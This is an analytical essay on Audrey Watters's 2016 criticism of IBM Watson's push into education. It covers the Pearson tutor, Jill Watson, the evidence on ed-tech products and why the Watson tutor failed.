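# Audrey Watters on IBM Watson and the promises companies make about AI in education

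## What IBM promised schools and colleges, 2011 to 2016

IBM Watson began as a question-answering computer that beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM later put the name on a wide range of artificial intelligence products, and in 2016 it took them to education. Between January and October it announced work with a university, a children's television producer, a software company, a teachers' union, a school district and a textbook publisher. IBM called the technology "cognitive computing" and spoke of a new "cognitive era". Audrey Watters, an independent writer on education technology, thought the campaign sold far more than the products could do. (Education technology, or ed-tech, is the technology that schools, colleges and learners buy or use, together with the industry that makes it.)

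Watters took a master's degree in folklore at the University of Oregon in 2000 and began but did not finish a doctorate in comparative literature there. She then spent about two years at the International Society for Technology in Education, a nonprofit. In June 2010, frustrated by how little the press covered ed-tech, she started Hack Education, a website she wanted to keep free of advertising and investors' influence. On her *Disclosures* page, last updated in 2020, she reports taking no sponsorship or consulting work, owning no shares in technology or education companies, and living mainly on speaking fees. She reviewed the industry at length every year. The seventh review, *Top Ed-Tech Trends of 2016* (2016), ran to ten articles, and the ninth article, on personalization, deals with Watson.

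### How Watson answered a quiz question

On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A wrong answer costs money, so a good player has to know when not to buzz. Watson played without an internet connection. Its stored sources included Wikipedia, encyclopedias, dictionaries, religious texts, novels and plays, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

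The program first analyzed the clue. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues explain in *Building Watson* (2010) that most clues contain a word showing what type of thing the answer is. In a clue about a "maneuver" from the 1500s that speeds up a game and involves two pieces of the same color, the type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The program had to split other clues into parts. To name the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it could first find the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then choose among them.

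Watson then searched the stored text and drew candidate answers from what it found, about 200 of them according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. It removed the weakest with a quick scoring step that took little computation. It gathered more evidence for the rest and scored that evidence by many separate methods, over 100 according to slides from IBM (2010). A machine-learning model combined these scores into a single estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right. Watson buzzed only if the highest estimate passed a set level, called the confidence threshold. The whole process took about three seconds.

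Watson's precision (right answers divided by questions attempted) depended heavily on the confidence threshold for answering. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it answered only the 50 it was surest of, and its confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, all 40 right answers would be among those 50 and its precision would be 80%. If its confidence scores were meaningless, it would get only 20 of the 50 right, and its precision would stay at 40%. The team estimated that Watson had to attempt about 70% of questions with precision above 80% to compete with champions.

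Every contestant must respond in the final round, so Watson had to answer. It responded "Toronto" to a clue in the category "US Cities", adding five question marks to show its low confidence.

### Why tutoring is a different task

A quiz clue has one right answer, which is usually in the stored text, and each clue is answered independently of the last. Nothing in the procedure represents the person asking. A tutor, by contrast, has to work out why a student got something wrong. The student may have made a slip, may never have learned an earlier step, or may hold a mistaken idea that will cause the same error again. The tutor then has to decide whether to give a hint, set an easier problem, explain it another way or move on. A student who asks what osmosis is can receive a correct paragraph and understand none of it, and a high confidence score for the paragraph would not show whether the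 student understood it.

Teaching software therefore needs to estimate what the student knows, update that estimate after each answer, and choose what to do next. An intelligent tutoring system is software of this kind. It sets problems and uses the student's answers to pick hints or next steps, as a tutor would. In EDUCAUSE Review's *4 FAQs About Watson as Tutor*, a video interview from 2017, IBM's speaker described one component that handles language and another that estimates where the student stands and selects a response. The second relied on "learner models", which used data such as how often a student had tried a question or rewound a video. The *Jeopardy!* victory was good evidence for the language component but no evidence for the learner models, because the quiz did not require them.

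"Personalized learning" is a much looser term. It generally means teaching adjusted to each student, usually by software that collects data on them. Watters pointed out on Hack Education that there was no agreed definition, and borrowed a list of five product types from Monica Bulger of the research institute Data & Society. In the simplest type, a student might only choose colors and an avatar. Others automate classroom chores or match materials to a student's level. The most ambitious is the intelligent tutor, which converses with the student and has too many possible responses to be a short decision tree. A company could fulfill a promise of personalized learning by delivering any of these.

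### The announcements

In 2013 IBM predicted a "classroom that will learn you" within five years, as Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Stirling, recalled in the Connected Learning Alliance's *IBM, Pearson and the Cognitive Infrastructure of Education* (2016). In October 2014 its education team promised a Watson assistant for teachers by 2016. Madda (2015) reported in *Watson Beat Jeopardy. But Can It Beat Teacher Burnout and Fix Education?* that IBM repeated the promise in July 2015 at a conference of the American Federation of Teachers, a union. IBM's Stanley Litow told members that the tool would be free and would show lesson plans, videos and test questions as a map of connected ideas. A pilot with third-grade teachers would start that fall. Teachers wanted to know who would vet the material, and whether a tool tried only in third grade would suit a kindergarten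 or twelfth-grade class.

IBM's first deal of 2016 was a research project with the University of Michigan. In mid-January Engadget (2016) described Project Sapphire as an adviser that would guide undergraduates through courses, activities and eventually careers. The University of Michigan's *U-M, IBM partner on advanced conversational computing system* describes it more narrowly, as a $4.5 million collaboration to build an adviser for computer science and engineering majors and train it on recorded conversations between students and human advisers. Students would use it for routine questions, and it could hand a conversation over to a person. IBM called the work a three-year "grand challenge", and the researchers expected to have the adviser running "within the next couple years".

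On 27 April, IBM and Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit that makes *Sesame Street*, announced a three-year agreement to develop products that would adapt to each preschooler's preferences and aptitude (Sesame Workshop and IBM, *Plan to develop adaptive learning products and platform for use at home*, 2016). Herold (2016), in *Personalized Learning for Preschool*, reported that the products would use Sesame characters and respond to children's skills, interests and stage of development. The partners named no product or release date. They were still trying out formats and planned to show prototypes to people in education and technology.

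The Blackboard agreement, announced on 29 June, was mostly about computing infrastructure. Blackboard sells software that schools and colleges use to set and collect assignments, and IBM was to run Blackboard's 28 data centers and help move its applications to the public cloud. Darrow (2016), in *IBM and Amazon Are Sorta Strange Bedfellows in Blackboard Deal*, noted that this cloud belonged to Amazon, IBM's competitor, which IBM's press release did not mention. The Watson part of the agreement was vague. The companies agreed to develop "cognitive educational solutions" together, but the text in MC Press Online's *Blackboard Inc. and IBM Enter Strategic Relationship* does not describe any.

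On 28 September, the IBM Foundation and the union formally announced Teacher Advisor, the tool Litow had talked about in 2015. The Foundation described it as a free online resource with hundreds of vetted mathematics lessons and teaching techniques, which teachers could tailor to their classes. The Taipei Times reported that the tool would work with the Common Core, a set of US learning goals for each grade. For a goal such as measuring area by counting squares, it would list the earlier skills students needed and provide exercises for teaching the goal in parts. About 200 teachers had tried it. One of them, a special-education teacher in Rhode Island, said it saved a lot of time because mathematics teachers had already checked the material. Litow wanted to "make Watson the teacher coach", and promised that nobody would use teachers' queries to evaluate them.

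Its deadline is less clear. Carnegie Corporation's *IBM International Foundation* (2016), the record of a grant made in March, gives June 2016 as the date of a first release for third-grade mathematics, but the grant paid for pilot testing, so the date may refer to a trial version. *IBM Foundation collaborates with AFT and education leaders to use Watson* (Christian, 2016) reproduces part of the September press release, in which Litow planned to reach all elementary school teachers in the country before the end of the year. The Taipei Times gave the same deadline but only for third-grade mathematics teachers, with other grades and subjects to follow. Litow also conceded that the program would be incomplete when it came out.

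In October IBM and Apple released Watson Element, an iPad app for teachers. According to IBM's description in MacPrices' *First IBM Watson Education App for iPad Delivers Personalized Learning*, the app gathered a student's grades, attendance, behavior and interests on one screen, let teachers add notes, such as an upcoming soccer match, and helped them form small groups. Much of this was record-keeping. A more ambitious function, which involved Watson's language processing and a companion product, Watson Enlight, was to recommend lesson material suited to a particular child. If a student was struggling with algebra, the system might suggest visual material that involved basketball. CIO reported that about 150 educators in four schools in the Coppell district in Texas were already using the app, and that the district planned to give it to all its teachers by the following year. IBM charged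 a yearly price per student plus a setup fee.

In the biggest announcement, on 25 October, IBM and Pearson (2016) promised a tutor inside the digital course materials that Pearson, the world's largest education company, sold to colleges. A student stuck on a biology chapter could type a question in ordinary language. Watson would answer it, ask questions in return, judge the student's replies, spot common misconceptions and offer hints. Instructors would learn which students needed help. The companies said older adaptive software gave "only a partial view" of what a student understood because it relied on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. They were promising a full intelligent tutoring system, with a learner model as well as a search engine.

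A pilot was already running and would expand through 2017 and 2018, starting with a Pearson product line called Revel, according to the Daily Herald's *Pearson taps IBM's Watson as tutor*. Some outsiders thought the plan reasonable. Rose Luckin, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education, said in Times Higher Education's *Elementary, Watson?* (2016) that a good system could cover the basics and leave the more complicated teaching to lecturers. The magazine also cited Jill Watson, a program that had answered questions in a Georgia Tech course forum that year, as a sign the approach might work.

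### What the companies stood to gain

Pearson needed a new business. Its textbook sales were slumping and US college enrollments were falling, the Daily Herald reported, while IBM wanted revenue growth from practical uses of Watson. Neither company would disclose the terms of the deal or how much it expected to earn. Williamson wrote for the Connected Learning Alliance that Pearson had restructured in 2016 and had apparently closed its own center for data and adaptive learning. Pearson still had a place in a great many colleges, while IBM had the software but no comparable access to them.

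In EdScoop's *IBM deal expands Watson’s behind-the-scenes presence in higher education*, Alex Kaplan, who led sales for Watson Education, described education as IBM's next large market after healthcare and said IBM planned to act as a broker of education services. The Blackboard contract fits that plan, since IBM would also resell Blackboard's products. Teacher Advisor fits it less well, because the tool was free and IBM had suggested in 2015 that the group behind it might become a separate nonprofit. Teacher Advisor may have helped Watson's reputation among teachers, but IBM was not going to make money from it directly.

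### Which promises anyone could check

The most modest products had the firmest dates. A third-grade teacher could check by January 2017 whether Teacher Advisor was available, and within another year Coppell could count how many of its teachers had the app. The Pearson tutor had a set period for expansion but no target number of courses or students. Its functions were still specific enough to test, since an evaluator could type in a wrong answer and see whether the program identified the misconception. None of the partners set a target for grades or course completion that could show whether students learned more. IBM and Pearson came closest when they wrote that constant access to tutoring "may become the difference" between finishing a required course and dropping out.

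The tutor was "intended" to make Watson available to millions of college students and professors, and the same press release gives Pearson's reach in US colleges as 13 million students a year. That figure counts people who already used Pearson's digital products and doesn't forecast how many would talk to Watson.

IBM also made claims that no result could contradict. Harriet Green, the IBM executive in charge of Watson's education business, said in April that IBM and Sesame Workshop aimed to "transform the way in which children learn and teachers teach". In October she used "transform" again for the iPad app, and IBM routinely described the division as "transforming education worldwide". Green said of the Pearson tutor, then a pilot, "we are changing the way college students learn". Tim Bozik, Pearson's president of global product, was more restrained two weeks later, saying in Times Higher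 Education that the tutor would be "very much a supplementary resource".

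## Watters's case against the Watson campaign, 2016

Watters published her main text on Watson on 19 December 2016, eight weeks after the Pearson announcement. It is a short passage, "IBM Watson and the 'Cognitive Era'", in her long essay on personalization, and much of it is quotation.

Watters begins by writing on Hack Education that IBM is "perhaps" the company with the biggest advertising budget for its version of personalized learning, though she gives no figure. She adds that IBM had been running television ads for about a year. She calls the *Jeopardy!* win a PR stunt meant to show how well Watson handled questions and answers. It was also a hard technical test. She then lists IBM's 2016 partners in very short sentences, one of which names the teachers' union, but she doesn't comment on Teacher Advisor.

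Watters takes the substance of her criticism from Ben Williamson, who describes what IBM and Pearson were after, and Roger Schank, an AI researcher who attacks the word "cognitive". She herself concludes that IBM's idea of how the brain works and learns will shape the systems it builds, and that its advertisements will shape what the public takes intelligence to be.

### What "cognitive" meant

Schank had written two angry posts about IBM that spring on his blog, Education Outrage: *Could IBM stop lying about Watson already* (2016) in April and *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research* (2016) in May. Watters introduces him as a pioneer of "cognitive computing", but that was IBM's term. Schank's field was cognitive science, which he helped found in 1977 and where "cognitive" referred to human thinking. Watters also reports him as arguing that the word no longer has any meaning, but his complaint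 was closer to the opposite, that he knew what the word meant and IBM was using it for something else.

Schank said that Watson was doing text search. People cannot search millions of pages for matching key words, he argued, so a program that does this is not imitating how people think. He wanted research on knowledge representation (storing what is known in a form a program can reason with) and case-based reasoning (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one). In the 1980s one of his doctoral students wrote CHEF, which invented recipes from earlier ones. Schank was "sure" it was better than IBM's cooking program, though he offered no comparison. He feared that researchers would abandon such work if they believed IBM had already solved the problem.

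"Matching key words" is an incomplete description of the *Jeopardy!* system, which also weighed the evidence for each answer. Schank's argument about teaching was stronger. In another post that May, he argued that a real AI mentor would have to diagnose a student's difficulty and keep adjusting its help until the student understood. He thought someone could build such a program. IBM and Pearson promised something close to this in October, so Schank's description is a fair standard for judging their tutor.

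Schank's verdict that Watson "does no thinking at all" is less useful. He called himself a "fleshist": if a person and a machine produced the same sentence, he would credit only the person with a thought. On that view no program thinks, including his own, so a school can't use his verdict to judge whether Watson would help a student. He even allowed that searching millions of pages of text could probably help in health care.

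IBM's staff did define "cognitive". According to VDC Research, which reported on a day of IBM presentations, they said an artificial intelligence system would tell a doctor what to do, while a cognitive system would give the doctor information and leave the decision to the doctor. Rob High, IBM's chief technology officer for Watson, preferred the term "augmented intelligence". This definition doesn't require a machine to think, but IBM's web pages, as Williamson quoted them for the Connected Learning Alliance, described Watson as "a cognitive technology that can think like a human". IBM claimed more for Watson on its website than in its presentations, and this inconsistency supports Schank's complaint better than his argument about key words does.

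The television advertisements also used the grand meaning. Schank went through one of them line by line on Education Outrage. In it, Watson greets a teacher by name, says it has read that her job is the hardest in the world, and offers to tailor a curriculum to each student by "cross referencing aptitude, development, and geography". When she asks how to keep the children quiet, Watson replies that there is no known solution. Schank objected that even the small talk would need a model of conversation, which Watson didn't have.

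This advertisement is the kind Watters had in mind when she wrote that marketing would shape the public's understanding of intelligence. Neither she nor Schank had evidence of what viewers concluded from it, and a viewer may well have taken the whole scene as a joke. In May, Schank recalled an older observation that supports their view. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by picking up key words in what people typed. People confided in it anyway, which upset Weizenbaum.

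Schank sold courses himself. He was president and chief executive of Socratic Arts, which designed curricula for schools, universities and corporations, and in 2012 he founded XTOL, which produced learn-by-doing courses for universities, according to Edge's *Roger Schank*. The conflict of interest was direct in the April post, which opens by attacking the idea that Watson could replace data scientists and mentions a life insurance company that was a client for "one of our data analytics courses". Watters doesn't mention this in the essay, although she was careful to disclose her own finances. Readers can check Schank's arguments without trusting him, so his commercial interest does little to weaken them, but readers should have been told about it.

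### Williamson on measurement

Williamson worried about what would happen if the technology worked. A tutor that adapts to each student has to monitor what each student does. The records amount to a continuous test, and could be combined for a class, a college, a district or a country. Pearson had suggested in an earlier report on AI that such analysis would call "into question the need for international testing". Governments judge schools by test results, so the companies that ran the software would supply the measurements used to judge schools. Williamson called this "a cognitive infrastructure of accountability" and thought IBM and Pearson wanted to build it into the background of education, where few people would notice it.

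Williamson's evidence, a forecast by Pearson and an announcement about a study aid for college students, is enough to show an ambition. He conceded in the Connected Learning Alliance piece that the partnership "may be focused on college students" for now. Watters began her quotation just after this concession, so her readers learned of the ambition but not its current limit.

The two criticisms Watters borrowed also partly conflict. If Schank was right that Watson understood nothing, it could hardly work out the best lesson for each of millions of students. Both criticisms could still be right if schools came to rely on poor measurements, and Williamson came close to saying this when he warned that the systems might discriminate against some groups of students. He and Watters did not reach their views separately, since the piece of his that she quoted, published three weeks earlier, had itself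 quoted a line from one of her talks.

### Who vouches for the products

Earlier in the essay, Watters complains more generally about evidence. "Knewton claims Knewton's personalized learning products work", she writes, and repeats the sentence for Pearson, Blackboard, McGraw-Hill and Front Row. She says organizations that lobby for personalized ed-tech or invest in it make the same claim.

A seller's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because a company with an excellent product would also praise it. Watters needed independent information about quality, and she took it from *Personalized Learning*, Monica Bulger's 2016 working paper for Data & Society. Bulger judged the quality of many systems to be low. She reported that most product websites described the contribution of teachers or learning scientists as minimal and late, and that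 companies did not field-test products before schools adopted them and offered little research beyond testimonials and anecdotes. Most of this shows that good evidence was missing, which is a weaker finding than Watters's summary that the products "aren't very good".

Watters also left out something favorable to IBM. Bulger described intelligent tutors as "more promise than reality" but named Watson as one of three "promising prototypes", along with AutoTutor and Carnegie Learning's Cognitive Tutor. This may be weak evidence for Watson, since Bulger's only reference for it is a 2012 work by High, apparently the same Rob High who was IBM's chief technology officer for Watson.

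### One district in four

Watters's example from Bulger is Fuse, an iPad algebra app from the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. The publisher hired a research company, Empirical Education, to test it in four California school districts in the 2010–2011 school year. About 400 students used the app and 600 used the textbook version of the same course, MindShift reported.

The publisher's first announced results came from a single school in Riverside. MacDailyNews (2012) carried the announcement on 20 January. Over 78% of the app's users had scored "proficient" or "advanced" on the state test, compared with 59% of students who used the textbook. The headline of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's *Student Math Scores Jump 20 Percent with HMH Algebra Curriculum* was wrong even about Riverside, because a 19-point difference in the share of students reaching those levels does not mean that scores were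 20% higher. The publisher also left out the other three districts. MindShift's *Study Shows Algebra iPad App Improves Scores in One School* repeated the figures. It was later corrected to note that they came from Riverside's own research and that Empirical Education had not yet released its results for all four districts.

Those results later showed that, on average, students with the app did about as well as students with the textbook. Empirical Education did confirm a gain in Riverside equivalent to nine percentile points, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th.

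A company can exaggerate an app's effect by choosing which site to report. Suppose four districts have equal numbers of students, and an app adds nine points in one district and nothing in the other three. The average gain is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 points, so a company that reports only the best district overstates the average fourfold. Luck can also produce a best district. If the app does nothing and each district has an independent 5% chance of showing a gain by accident, the chance that at least one of the four will show a gain is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With twenty districts, it would be about 64%.

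Bulger's account of the case, which Watters quotes in full, needs two corrections. Bulger wrote that the publicity did not mention the other districts. This is true of the January announcement, but in a later one Houghton Mifflin Harcourt named all four and gave the disappointing average. (Its chief executive still concluded that technology "can have a significant impact on student achievement".)

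The other correction concerns random assignment. Bulger wrote that the Riverside teachers often used technology and had been selected for the study rather than randomly assigned. According to District Administration, the district did choose the school, which already had experience with technology. Engadget's *HMH Fuse and the future of K-12 mobile education on the iPad* (2011) reported that the teachers across the whole study were volunteers and that most had never touched an iPad. But the researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes, some to the app and some to the textbook. Each teacher therefore taught both groups, so general enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain why one group did better. It does affect whether other schools should expect the same gain. Riverside's teachers reported using the app much more than teachers elsewhere. The Riverside school also had only two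 teachers in the study, each with one iPad class, so one unusually strong class could have made a large difference.

Sellers' claims sometimes hold up under much more rigorous testing. The RAND Corporation and the Educational Testing Service ran a randomized trial of Carnegie Learning's algebra course, which combines the Cognitive Tutor software with classroom teaching. Education Week's *Learning Algebra* (2013) reported that more than 17,000 students in 147 schools took part. The course had no significant effect in the first year, but students taking it gained eight percentile points in the second. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal review service, recorded a significant positive effect on algebra in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2016), though it had reservations about the study. The gain is about as big as Riverside's, but it comes from a trial across seven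 states. Watters does not mention this trial, which was the best reason available in 2016 to think that a commercial tutoring program could work. The trial was not evidence for Watson, whose tutor was a different product still in the pilot stage.

### Forecasts as grounds for spending

The line Williamson had quoted, "the best way to predict the future is to issue a press release", comes from a talk Watters gave at Virginia Commonwealth University on 2 November 2016. It plays on the computer scientist Alan Kay's remark that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. She did not mention IBM or Watson in the talk. Williamson made the connection, warning that IBM and Pearson were marketing a vision of the future that their businesses depended on.

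In *The Best Way to Predict the Future*, Watters (2016) describes how people predict a future they would profit from. Investors, administrators, politicians and journalists hear the prediction so often that they begin to treat it as fact. An administrator then cites it to justify spending that helps bring that future about. Nobody checks later whether the prediction was right, particularly if it was vague or set far in the future. Her main example is Sebastian Thrun, a founder of the online course company Udacity, who said in 2012 that in fifty years only ten institutions would deliver higher education and that Udacity might be one of them. Watters points out that the United States alone had 4,726 degree-granting institutions in 2012–2013, 46% more than in 1980.

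She also examined two professional forecasters. One was the consulting firm Gartner, which predicted in 2011 that annual tablet shipments would pass 300 million by 2015, half of them iPads. About 207 million tablets shipped that year, including 50 million iPads, so Gartner overestimated iPad shipments by a factor of three. In October 2006 it had advised Apple to stop making hardware, less than three months before Apple introduced the iPhone. Gartner is best known for the "Hype Cycle", a curve on which a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a "plateau of productivity". Watters objected that the curve does not allow for technologies that fail. Gartner also kept its method secret and removed technologies from the curve each year without explaining what had become of them.

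The other forecaster was the New Media Consortium, a nonprofit whose annual *Horizon Report* named technologies that colleges would soon adopt. Its experts narrowed a long list to six by ranking and voting. The consortium never reviewed its earlier lists, but Watters went through twelve years of them and found the predictions "almost all wrong in some way or another". In 2007 the experts chose virtual worlds, and in 2010 they predicted that open content, such as free textbooks, would be widely adopted in less than a year. "Collaborative learning", a pick for schools in 2016, was too vague to be proved wrong. By her count, some form of mobile computing appeared in ten of the eleven years from 2006 to 2016.

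The Gartner examples don't show how often the firm's forecasts fail. A firm that got nine hundred of a thousand forecasts right would still leave a critic a hundred failures to cite. The *Horizon Report* is better evidence because Watters considered the whole series, but "wrong in some way" is a loose standard. It covers forecasts that came true a few years late as well as those that never did, and a college that prepared early for mobile phones did not waste its money. Even Gartner's tablet forecast was right that schools would have a great many tablets to choose from.

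Watters said she was "not terribly concerned" about the forecasts' accuracy. She cared more about how they affected decisions, but she had less evidence of that. She imagined a funding proposal that cited Gartner or the *Horizon Report*, which is plausible, but she named no college that had bought something because of a forecast. To test her claim, someone would have to check real proposals and find out whether the forecast had prompted the purchase or had been cited to support a decision that administrators had already made.

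Some of IBM's statements do fit her description. In *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, wrote that there was "every reason to believe" that human work would become more interesting, challenging and valuable in the "Cognitive Era". He gave no date or measure for this. IBM's "classroom that will learn you" did have a deadline, so anyone who remembered the prediction could check it in 2018. Watters thought few people in ed-tech would remember. In a companion article to her 2016 review, which collected the year's predictions, she wrote that people were again calling virtual reality the next big thing "because ed-tech suffers from amnesia".

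### Skinner's teaching machine

In the December essay, Watters called personalized learning the latest term for what the psychologist B. F. Skinner had called "programmed instruction" in the 1950s, meaning lessons in small steps that students work through at their own pace. She later wrote a history of the subject, *Teaching Machines* (2021), and discussed it in an interview with EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education.

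Skinner liked to tell how he watched the teacher in his daughter's class and decided to invent a machine that would do better. He tried to bring the machine to market with Rheem Manufacturing but failed. Watters believes that Skinner cared about getting the science right and that the manufacturers did not. "The priority of a company is to make money", she said, and companies with less exacting ideas about teaching machines sold more of them. She concluded that ed-tech adoption does not depend on proof.

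The history supports a narrower claim than that, which is that in one case sales did not follow the inventor's scientific standards. We can't tell from sales whether Skinner's machine would have taught students better than the ones that sold. The history also complicates Watters's point about forecasters with a financial interest. Thomas Edison, who predicted in 1913 that books would soon be obsolete in schools, had money in educational film, and she compared him with Thrun. Skinner also wanted to sell a machine, yet she accepted that he sincerely wanted it to work.

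Watters did not think all ed-tech was bad. When the interviewer asked for a technology that had got things right, she named Desmos, a free online graphing calculator that students also use to draw cartoons with equations. She liked that its founder loved mathematics and wanted students to play with it, and that Desmos raised the question of why schools required families to buy a hundred-dollar Texas Instruments calculator.

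## What the Watson education products delivered

### Jill Watson

Jill Watson was a program that answered students' questions in the online forum of a Georgia Tech course on artificial intelligence. Ashok Goel, who taught the course, and his team built it using IBM's Watson software and about 40,000 questions from earlier versions of the course. They did not tell students that one of the teaching assistants was a program. Satya Nitta, who led IBM's research on AI for learning, said the aim was to see whether people would notice (Schaffhauser, 2016, *Pearson to Add Watson Smarts to Online Courseware*).

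The program's first answers were often "odd and irrelevant", but the team said that it eventually answered with "97 percent certainty". This figure was a confidence threshold, as on *Jeopardy!*, so the program replied only when its estimated chance of being right reached 97%. In a hypothetical case where students post 1,000 questions and the estimate reaches 97% for 300 of them, the program answers those 300 (30%) and leaves the rest to people. If its estimates are accurate, it should get at least 291 of the 300 right. If they are too high, it might get only 240 right, or 80%. Schaffhauser's article doesn't give the share of questions answered, which would show how much work the program saved, or the error rate, which would show how far students could trust it.

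Watters objected in 2016 that Jill Watson was a costly question-and-answer system and that answering questions was not teaching. In December 2019 she made "Chatbot Instructors" number 72 in Hack Education's *The 100 Worst Ed-Tech Debacles of the Decade*. She complained that the university's press release mentioned that students had not known Jill Watson was a chatbot, but showed no sign of ethical concern, and wrote, "Consent? It matters". Goel had said that bigger classes ask more questions but hardly any new ones, because students "tend to ask the same questions over and over again". Watters thought he should have redesigned the course so that they didn't have to ask.

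The university, which ran the experiment, said students reacted in a "uniformly positive" way when they learned the truth, but their approval afterwards did not amount to consent. Goel's team could have told the class at the start that one assistant might be a program, though some students would then have tried to work out which one it was.

Watters's point about redesign holds for some questions. If a hundred students ask when an assignment is due, a clearer course page is the simplest answer. But some students will ask anyway, and Goel wanted to give faster replies because he believed many people drop out of online courses for lack of support. A teacher could both improve the page and provide faster replies.

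Goel's group has since rebuilt Jill Watson on language models and restricted it to course materials that instructors have approved. AI-ALOE (2025), the research institute Goel directs, reported that more than 25 courses in Georgia had used it, including cybersecurity and English composition. The institute said preliminary data showed better grades, higher completion rates and deeper questions from students, but gave no figures for these gains.

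The institute's spring 2026 newsletter describes a version that instructors can set up in under an hour without an engineer. It also includes the best evidence so far, a randomized study of a version called MuDoC that adds diagrams from the course documents to its explanations. Students who used MuDoC gained more on a test afterwards than those who used a text-only chatbot or a textbook search tool. The newsletter omits the number of students and the size of the difference, and the developers were reporting on their own product.

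A "Socratic mode", in which Jill Watson would guide students by asking questions, was still a planned feature. So Watters's distinction between answering questions and teaching still applied to the program fairly well ten years later, though her complaint about cost was much weaker by then.

### How the Watson tutor worked

The Pearson tutor's task was harder, because it asked questions and had to judge what students wrote. Chang, Ventura and colleagues describe IBM and Pearson's design in *Dialogue-based tutoring at scale*. Subject experts divided a textbook into about 24 broad learning objectives and 110 narrower ones. They wrote questions and model answers for these and broke each model answer into separate points. They also wrote hints to draw out each point and replies to common misconceptions.

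When a student typed a message, one classifier identified its type, such as an answer, a question or a request for help. Another classifier compared answers with the model answer and labeled them correct, partially correct or incorrect. Rules then selected the tutor's next step, such as giving a hint, asking a narrower question, or turning the missing part of the answer into a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

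The learner model was based on a method for ranking players in competitive games. It treated each point in a model answer as an opponent with its own rating. Getting the point right counted as a win for the student, getting it wrong as a loss, and getting it partially right as a draw. The program updated both ratings after each answer, so it could estimate the student's mastery and the question's difficulty together without a large set of past results.

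This was an intelligent tutoring system, and Schank's description of Watson as text search does not fit it. It looked for misconceptions and adjusted its help, as he had said a mentor should, but only in ways that experts had prepared in advance.

Chang and colleagues' sample conversation also shows that a student could answer correctly without understanding the material, by copying a word from the tutor's hint. When the student types "idk" (I don't know) in a discussion of gender, the tutor replies that gender refers to "socially created differences" and asks how gender differences are primarily constructed. The student types "socially" and the tutor replies "Very good!"

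The tutor could answer a student's question only if it matched one that experts had written or that software had extracted from the textbook. In 2017, IBM's speaker told EDUCAUSE Review that the tutor would answer "all the questions" students have.

To prepare a typical textbook, the team collected roughly 35 student answers to each of about 1,000 hint questions, and experts graded them. In about a year, the companies wrote content for eight titles and completed the tutor for two. They believed they could reach about 30 titles a year. At 35,000 answers per title, they would have needed to collect and grade more than a million answers a year or accept less accurate grading.

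### What IBM and Pearson measured

By August 2018, Pearson was selling the tutor with three titles, in sociology, communications and American government, according to *Development and Deployment of a Large-Scale Dialog-based Intelligent Tutoring System* (Afzal, Dhamecha and colleagues, 2019). More than 2,000 students at over 200 institutions used these titles that fall. Pearson reached 13 million US college students a year, so roughly one in 6,500 of them used the tutor that semester.

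In *Preliminary Evaluations of a Dialogue-Based Digital Tutor* (2018), Ventura said formal evaluations would begin that spring. Chang and colleagues planned laboratory studies with a control group. Afzal and colleagues later described two "controlled learning experiments", with 39 and 102 students. They reported how well the tutor understood students and what people thought of it, but not whether its users learned more than a control group.

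The tutor correctly identified the type of a student's message 95% of the time. Grading answers was harder, partly because the experts disagreed. In a sample of 1,065 student responses, the tutor rejected about 16% of the answers that one expert had marked correct, while a second expert rejected 22% of the same answers. The tutor also accepted about 6% of the answers that the first expert had marked incorrect, nearly twice the second expert's rate. These results were respectable for the time, but experts who read 236 conversations rated the tutor's feedback as appropriate only 66% of the time.

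The tutor's estimates of mastery had a correlation of 0.53 with students' scores on a test afterwards, which means they accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores. The estimates evidently reflected some of what students knew. But the correlation does not show that the tutor taught them any of it, because a student who already knew the chapter would do well both with the tutor and on the test.

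IBM's *Interactive Learning in a Conversational Intelligent Tutoring System Using Student Feedback* (2019) reported that more than half of the students surveyed thought the tutor helped them understand the content more than reading alone. Pearson had grounds to quote satisfied students, as it did in a marketing video. Neither the survey nor the video shows whether a college's students would pass more courses with the tutor.

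### Why the tutor failed

In *A Cautionary AI tale*, Toppo (2024) interviewed two people who had worked on the project, and they explained its failure differently. Nitta had persuaded IBM to spend more than $100 million on the project and assembled 130 technologists, 30 to 40 of them with doctorates. He wanted to build a tutor for any child with a laptop, and says he warned his bosses that it would take 25 years.

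In Nitta's account, some students talked to the tutor and others just typed "IDK". Even those who took part gradually wrote shorter answers and spent less time with it. The tutor had "little to no discernible impact" on learning. Nitta concluded that the idea itself was wrong. He argues that people learn from people, and that without a strong outside reason, few students will spend long enough with a machine to master a subject. He says several years of independent research showing large-scale benefits would change his mind.

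Kristen DiCerbo, an educational psychologist, spent more than a year on the project at Pearson. About 20 of her colleagues trained the system on students' answers and persuaded instructors to rate them. She remembers that it would handle a couple of questions well, but when a student asked something unexpected, it could not answer or its answer made no sense. She kept hoping the next version would be better. These failures fit the design, since the tutor could answer only questions it could match to a prepared list.

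DiCerbo blames the technology of the time. She changed her mind about AI in 2022, when she tried an early version of the language model GPT-4 and found that it could hold a conversation. Better language software should remove much of the problem if she is right, but students will lose interest in even a fluent tutor if Nitta is.

Watson's example can't settle this question, because the software was both dull and unreliable. A student might type "IDK" out of boredom or because the program had misunderstood the previous answer. *Impact of tutor errors on student engagement* (Afzal, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence for the second explanation, reporting that students behaved differently after a tutor made mistakes. Misreading the purpose of a message seemed to do more harm than misgrading an answer, although it happened less often. Better software could prevent some of these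 errors, but the paper doesn't show that students would then have stayed.

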